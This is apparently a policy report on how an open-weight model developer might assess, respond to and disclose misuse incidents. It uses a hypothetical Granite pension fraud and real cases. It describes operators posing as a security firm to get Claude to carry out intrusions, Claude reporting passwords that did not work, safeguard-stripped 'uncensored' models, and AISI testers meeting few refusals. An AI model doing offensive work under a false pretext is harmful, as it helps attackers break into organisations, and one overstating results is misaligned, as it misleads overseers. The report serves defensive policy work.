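In August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, to write its attack scripts. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET said it had not seen the program in an actual attack, but many headlines did not make this clear. About a week later, ESET reported that PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it while testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as experimental.

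Everyone agreed about the model, but the case involved no operation, victim or state. A developer that published a warning within two days would have warned of an attack that never happened. The person who receives such a report should ask where the file came from, because malware from a scanning site counts only as a hazard until someone finds a computer it has harmed.

Anthropic had far better evidence about a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. In November it reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The operators had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.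 Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. Some of the passwords Claude claimed to have found did not work.

Anthropic knew all this because the requests had passed through its service. It could estimate the model's share of the work, close the accounts and warn the targets. If the group had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had to reconstruct the campaign from whatever they found on the victims' machines. Still, Anthropic could not tell from its logs what the stolen information was worth to the victims. It also published little of its evidence that China was responsible, so outsiders largely had to trust its conclusion.

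Google's remedies show the same difference between closed and open models. PROMPTFLUX, another experimental program in Google's 2025 report, sends requests to Gemini, the company's closed model. Google disabled the developer's accounts and trained Gemini to refuse such requests. *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* (Joyce, 2025) lists similar measures after describing LAMEHUG, but no change to Gemini can affect a copy of Qwen. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Billy Leonard of Google worries about what happens when attackers download open models and weaken their safeguards.

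### What open-weight models can do in 2026

A state operation from 2026 with a clearly identified open-weight model is hard to find in public reports. Google's account from May describes plenty of state-linked activity, but the models it names are mostly Gemini. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to help build software for managing a network that hides where traffic comes from. Google does not say which model wrote the filler in CANFAIL or in LONGSTREAM, a related program that checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no apparent purpose. It also does not name the model behind the AI agents that a suspected Chinese group used against a Japanese technology firm.

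This is weak evidence that states avoid open weights. Google can read Gemini's logs, so it finds the people who use Gemini. An operator who used Granite to write the same filler on a private machine would look exactly like the operators of CANFAIL.

Capability tests suggest that open-weight models are becoming more useful to attackers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated from two kinds of test that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

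In the first test, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was only five months behind on the separate tasks but did worse on the simulated attack.

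The network had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would perform against a well-defended ministry. However, AISI made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The comparison also does not show whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. According to The Decoder, a later joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

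Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with offensive work. Cost was not an obstacle either, since AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Many attackers do not need the latest model. Lawfare describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague, unskilled instructions and let the models work out the technical steps. It argues that he could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Incident responders told Axios in 2025 that most attackers still relied on phishing and stolen passwords and did not need AI to do damage.

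### Counting the harm

Stolen information is hard to count as a loss because the victim still has it. The harm depends on what the thief can now do, which the amount of data measures poorly. A short list of informants can do more harm than a million photographs of public buildings. Staff should ask who is exposed and whether the victim can undo the exposure. A ministry can quickly change a stolen password, but it cannot easily change where its soldiers' families live. Because harm may take years to appear, staff should keep an entry open even if there is no known use of the files.

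To measure disruption, staff can record how long a service stopped, how many people needed it and how urgently they needed it. It is also useful to count lost working time. If 500 clerks can't work for two eight-hour days, they lose 8,000 working hours. If their ministry then pays overtime to clear the backlog, staff should count only the lost hours or the overtime, not both, since they are largely the same loss.

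Recovery costs include investigators' fees and the cost of cleaning infected machines, but not improvements the victim would have made anyway. Suppose a ministry spends $60,000 on investigators, $40,000 on reinstalling computers and $300,000 on a new email system it had already planned to buy. Its recovery costs are $100,000. A successful break-in nearly always causes some harm, because the victim has recovery costs even if the intruders took nothing. The materiality test therefore has to exclude trivial cases.

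Access that intruders keep for later use is the hardest to classify. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. The cost of finding and removing the intruders was already a harm, but the possible disruption was only a hazard.

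If executives counted the future blackout as harm, they would have to guess whether a war will happen. If they counted only the cost of cleaning up the intrusion, the case might look too small to matter. A developer can avoid this choice by allowing staff to treat a grave hazard as urgently as a critical incident without calling it one, since the water company needs the warning just as much in either case.

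### Should state backing lower the threshold?

There are good reasons to take state-backed operations more seriously. A state has the resources to try again after a failure, and it tends to pursue secrets whose loss can't be measured in money. A test based on financial loss would rank the theft of a country's defence plans below parcel fraud. A state's involvement may also suggest that a small theft is part of a larger operation.

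But an attack by criminals can harm its victims as much as one by a foreign-backed group. In 2024 a ransomware gang shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments for much of the American health system. Pharmacies had trouble filling prescriptions, and the attack cost the company's owner more than $2 billion. Criminals may also be quick to adopt new methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had planned to use a previously unknown software flaw in mass attacks, and had very probably used AI to find and exploit it. This was the first such case Google had identified.

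A lower threshold for states would also make the decision depend on attribution, which takes the longest to establish. More than two and a half years passed between the attack on the Winter Olympics and the American charges. A developer that needed to know who was responsible before choosing a threshold could wait as long, or rely on an early guess. State attackers who wanted their operation to look less important would also have another reason to pose as criminals.

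It is better to lower the threshold for certain targets and certain kinds of information, whoever attacks them. The policy might say:

IBM will investigate credible reports that someone has used a Granite model in an unauthorised intrusion. It will presume the harm is material if the model's use led to the theft of sensitive government, defence or medical records, or the interruption of an essential service.

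Under this wording, IBM would have investigated LAMEHUG if the malware had used Granite, and would have presumed material harm once Ukraine confirmed that the attackers had taken sensitive files. PromptLock would not qualify, because nobody used it in an intrusion. An attack on a hospital would get the same treatment whether criminals or Russian state-backed hackers carried it out. The wording refers to sensitive records because governments mark many unimportant papers as confidential. Executives could still reject the presumption in writing if the attackers had taken only trivial files, such as a seating plan. State backing would help staff decide how soon to start and which authorities to call, and a moderate-confidence attribution is enough for those decisions.

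## Responding and disclosing when the weights cannot be recalled

Suppose IBM's executives have decided that the pension fraud, in which a gang used a fine-tuned copy of Granite to steal $4,000 from each of 80 people, is a critical misuse incident. Suppose also that the model file on the gang's server is identical to "Kind Letters", a model somebody posted on Hugging Face that people have downloaded 900 times.

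A company that runs its own model could close the gang's account that afternoon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' practices, OpenAI says it can roll back a model worldwide or restrict what the model does, and Z.ai says it can roll one back within 12 hours. Neither company can roll back or restrict a copy that someone has downloaded.

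Closing an account does not always stop the user either. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave virologists access to Anthropic's Claude in a country where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the reseller was back within days under new identities, but Anthropic could see it return. IBM would not see the gang start again, so most of its response is to tell others what it knows.

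### The first steps

IBM should save the evidence first, because the person who posted "Kind Letters" may delete it on hearing of a complaint. Staff should download the model and its page, note the account name, and ask Hugging Face to keep its records before taking the page down. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep incident documents for at least five years, which is sensible for other developers too because fraud trials are slow.

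The next step is to warn people. IBM doesn't know who the victims are, but their bank does, so IBM can describe the emails to the bank, which can then write to its customers. Other pension providers need the same description, because the gang can easily copy another company's letterhead. The warning need not mention Granite; it only has to tell pensioners that no real provider will ask them to move their savings to a "safe" account.

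The police already have the server but may not know about "Kind Letters". IBM should tell them before it asks anyone to remove the page. Its staff should also have checked by now whether any statutory deadline applies. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that AI companies define incidents in advance, promptly notify a government agency that can help contain the damage, and then strengthen their defences. The paper is about threats to national security, but the advice to prepare applies more widely. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and contacts in government agencies. IBM could do the same at little cost.

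IBM should then alert the companies that host or distribute Granite. It already has a contact at each of its launch partners because it sends them new weights about a week before each release. The alert should give the file's hash, the name of the derivative, the evidence of fraud and what IBM wants the recipient to do. None of these steps should wait for the executives' decision on materiality.

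### What each remedy can reach

IBM could take down its Granite page on Hugging Face. This would stop new downloads from that page, but the gang would keep its copy and other accounts would still offer theirs. It would also make it harder for a hospital to check its file against the original. Removal makes sense mainly when the official files are themselves dangerous, for instance because an intruder has tampered with them.

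Removing "Kind Letters" would do more good, because it would deny the next gang a ready-made tool. Hugging Face might not agree to remove it. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. The site took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many modified models remained, and Stokel-Walker asks how well the site follows its own content policy. A model that writes warm letters to older people looks harmless, so IBM would have to send Hugging Face proof of the fraud.

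Copies can also survive on other sites. In November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled them, but one copy was still available through Ollama. The scan suggests that a host could search its whole site for a file that IBM had identified. The search would find only exact copies, though, so it could miss compressed ones, and IBM notes that Ollama compresses models by default.

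IBM cannot end the gang's licence to use Granite, because Apache 2.0 grants its permissions irrevocably and committing fraud does not breach its terms. IBM could publish the next Granite under stricter terms, as Meta does with Llama. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations, and gives separate addresses for faults in the model, risky output and security bugs. Stricter terms give a developer some leverage over a law-abiding company that hosts a harmful derivative, but they are unlikely to deter people who are already committing fraud.

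If tests showed that the original Granite wrote the same emails, IBM could train a safer version or improve Granite Guardian, its optional filter. IBM Research plans to turn attacks reported through its bug bounty into training data for later models, and it could do the same with the gang's prompts. IBM could then update watsonx.ai and the six other IBM products with Granite built in. To retire the old version on watsonx.ai sooner, it would need an exception to its usual 90 days' notice. Everyone else would have to install the new version themselves, and the gang would have no reason to do so.

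Sharing technical indicators targets the crime rather than the model. Indicators are traces defenders can search for, such as the web address in the emails, the bank accounts or the hash of the model file. An email company can block the address the same evening, even though the gang still has Granite. But the gang can register another address, so indicators lose their value quickly. Maier (2026) writes in *AI in the Crosshairs* that Anthropic's latest misuse report supplies indicators for each case.

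Closed developers can also pass information to open ones, because wrongdoers often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway and that the wider effort used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI therefore had evidence about the use of these models that their developers probably lacked.

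IBM fully controls only its next release. It could add the gang's prompts to its release tests and check how easily fine-tuning turns the model into a tool for fraud. OpenAI did something similar before it published gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the company delayed the release for more safety tests, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. The tests couldn't prevent that, but OpenAI had at least estimated how much harm such versions could do.

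### Why a patch is the wrong starting point

The FMTI's sample answer on misuse, printed beside IBM's answer, includes a promise to report publicly on every confirmed incident "within 7 days of a patch being implemented". Its sample answer on security incidents is almost the same, and the rule makes sense for those incidents. If a flaw lets intruders into an online service, the company fixes it for all customers at once and can then describe it without helping the next intruder.

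There may be nothing to patch in the pension fraud case. Granite wrote a polite letter, as people want it to, and the fraud lay in who sent the letter and why. If there is nothing to patch, the sample promise, read literally, would never require a report. If IBM trained a version that refused such requests and needed 90 days to do it, it could publish on day 97 and still keep the promise. Old copies would be as useful to fraudsters on day 97 as on day 1, so the delay would have protected hardly anyone.

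IBM's rules for software vulnerabilities have the same weakness when applied to misuse. The company does not confirm a vulnerability until it has finished its analysis and issued any necessary fix, and it asks researchers to wait at least 30 days after the fix before they publish. Under the misuse policy, the Granite team must follow PSIRT's policies, so staff could reasonably think these rules also cover misuse. IBM should state that they don't, and count the time for disclosure from the decision that an incident is critical.

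### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Developers of closed models publish the most about misuse. In 2025, OpenAI issued collections of cases in February, June and October, and Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November. OpenAI's October collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), noted that more of the people the company banned seemed to be using several companies' models.

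OpenAI also publishes shorter reports between its collections, as it did in August 2024 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) deals with one fake expert group and has sections on the actor, its use of AI, its other activity and its impact. OpenAI says the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a long report that covers seven kinds of harm from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases are its most notable ones and not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

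Even a developer with logs may not know how much harm a user did. OpenAI thought one romance scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not verify their figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI rated five on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given. The operators' reports were unreliable. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that OpenAI passed information about this operation and an Iranian one to the authorities.

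Open-weight developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute found regular reports from Meta about influence operations on its social networks, but none about misuse of its AI models. For Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, it lists Chinese rules that require providers to report incidents and users' misuse to the authorities. The Chinese government may therefore know of cases that the public does not, although the rules concern AI services and may not cover downloaded copies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) notes that the Foundation Model Transparency Index team prepared the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not submit their own. A blank entry for either company therefore means only that the team found no disclosure.

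| Organisation | What it publishes | What it withholds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Case studies with the actor, methods and likely impact | Personal details in screenshots; in October 2026, the number of accounts and the ultimate operators |
| Anthropic | Case studies of notable misuse; the number of accounts it bans | In its biology cases, the researchers, institutions, countries and pathogens |
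| Meta | Reports on its social networks; addresses for complaints about Llama | Any report on misuse of its AI models |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No misuse reports in the Future of Life Institute's comparison | Whatever they report to the Chinese authorities |
| Frontier Model Forum | The kinds of information its members have agreed to share | The information itself |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI companies support. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* says that the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the members have used it.

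The pension fraud would fit the forum's definitions badly in any case. The forum defines "threats" as unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, whereas anyone may download Granite. It defines dangerous capabilities as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons. The six companies on its board are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM is not among them, so it would probably need to approach them individually.

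### How soon to publish

Early publication lets other people act. A bank that reads about the fraud may recognise 30 cases of its own, and another developer may find the same gang among its customers. Outsiders also have no other way to learn what IBM knows. If a company can postpone bad news indefinitely, it may never publish it.

The arguments for waiting are strongest for particular details. The police want no publicity before an arrest, because the gang would wipe its other machines. The victims may not want their neighbours to know that they were deceived. If IBM published the prompts or named "Kind Letters" while the page was still up, it would advertise the tool to every fraudster who read the notice. IBM can meet all these concerns and still warn the public on the first day about emails that mention a "safe" account.

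Premature blame is hard to undo. An early notice that named the person who posted "Kind Letters" might accuse someone who had made it for a care home. Anthropic withheld the names in its biology cases partly because some of the scientists may have intended no harm, and it admitted that it could not be certain what the research was for. Publicity can also help people who run influence operations, because they can use a company's statement that they are dangerous to impress whoever pays them. IBM should therefore describe an operation's measured effects and leave out any of the operators' boasts that it can't check.

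When a finding changes, IBM should add a dated correction to the original notice and leave the old text visible. It should also send the correction to everyone who received the first version. For example, if Hugging Face had removed a derivative because of a mistaken match, the derivative's owner would be unlikely to get the page back unless IBM told the site about the error.

### A timeline and a sample notice

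A developer needs separate time limits for acknowledgement, determination and disclosure. IBM's 48 hours would be a reasonable limit for a person to reply after a report arrives. Executives should have five business days, also counted from the report's arrival, to decide whether the incident is critical. The company should then publish within 14 days of that decision. It may extend the 14 days only for a reason, such as a police request, that it records in writing with an end date.

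| Time | What happens | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 (Monday 13 April) | The security firm's report arrives | Acknowledgement and determination start |
| Hour 3 | Staff check for legal deadlines, save the files and copy the "Kind Letters" page | |
| Hour 20 | A member of staff replies to the firm; IBM describes the emails to the bank and other pension providers | Acknowledgement ends (limit: hour 48) |
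| Day 2 | IBM tells the police about "Kind Letters", and they agree to its removal | |
| Day 3 | Hugging Face saves its records and removes the page; IBM sends the hash to other hosts | |
| Day 5 | Tests show that the original Granite writes equally convincing emails | |
| Day 7 | Executives decide that the incident is critical | Determination ends (limit: day 7); disclosure starts |
| Day 8 | The police ask IBM in writing not to publish before day 18 or an arrest, whichever comes first | |
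| Day 16 | The police arrest the gang | |
| Day 17 | IBM publishes a notice | Disclosure ends (limit: day 21) |
| Day 30 | IBM updates the notice with new evidence from the police | |

The notice could be short. The example below is for an invented model, Larch, so that nobody mistakes it for a statement by IBM.

> **Misuse of a modified copy of Larch 2.1 8B (30 April).** In March, a criminal group used a modified copy of our model Larch 2.1 8B to write emails in the name of a pension provider. Eighty people who received these emails lost $4,000 each, or $320,000 in total. We have confirmed that the group's model came from Larch 2.1 8B and that it wrote the emails to 55 of the victims. It probably wrote the emails to the other 25, but we have not seen those emails. A hosting site has removed the modified model at our request. Other copies may still be in use, and we cannot switch them off.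 We are adding this kind of fraud to the tests for our next release. Anyone asked to move their pension to a "safe" account can check the request by phoning their provider on the number printed on an old statement. We will update this notice by 13 May, and our misuse team welcomes corrections or further information.

The notice doesn't name the bank or the derivative, and gives separate levels of confidence for the two groups of victims. If the police then recovered ten of the deleted emails, the update on 13 May would raise the number of cases confirmed by the developer from 55 to 65, with 15 still probable and the total loss unchanged.

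### What zero reports can show

A developer that has published no notices may have received no reports, received some and rejected them all, or found a critical incident and kept it private. IBM's policy makes disclosure optional, so an outsider can't tell which of these happened. It would help if IBM published how many reports of misuse it received each year, and how many of those it investigated, found critical and disclosed. If it had received forty and found none critical, for example, readers would know that people use the reporting channel, whereas a total of zero might mean only that nobody can find it.

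Even an honest report of zero incidents is weak evidence that none occurred if the developer hears about few of them. If each incident has the same chance p of producing a report, independently of the others, the chance of receiving no reports after N incidents is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose that investigators identify the model in one case out of five, and that somebody then tells the developer in one out of four of those cases, so that p is 5 per cent. After 20 incidents, the developer would still have a 36 per cent chance of having received no reports. That chance would fall below one in 20 only after 59 incidents. If half of all incidents produced a report, it would fall below one in 20 after five.

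The design of the reporting channel affects p. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes reporting systems by who can report, whether reporting is enforced, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether near misses are covered, among other things. A voluntary channel that accepts only realised harm will collect fewer reports from the same events than a compulsory one that includes near misses. At the end of 2025, outsiders in the United States also had no national total to compare with a company's figures, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described calls for a central database.

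The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic can fill 154 pages because it can see what its customers do. IBM has no such logs for Granite, so a buyer cannot conclude from its fewer published incidents that Granite is misused less.
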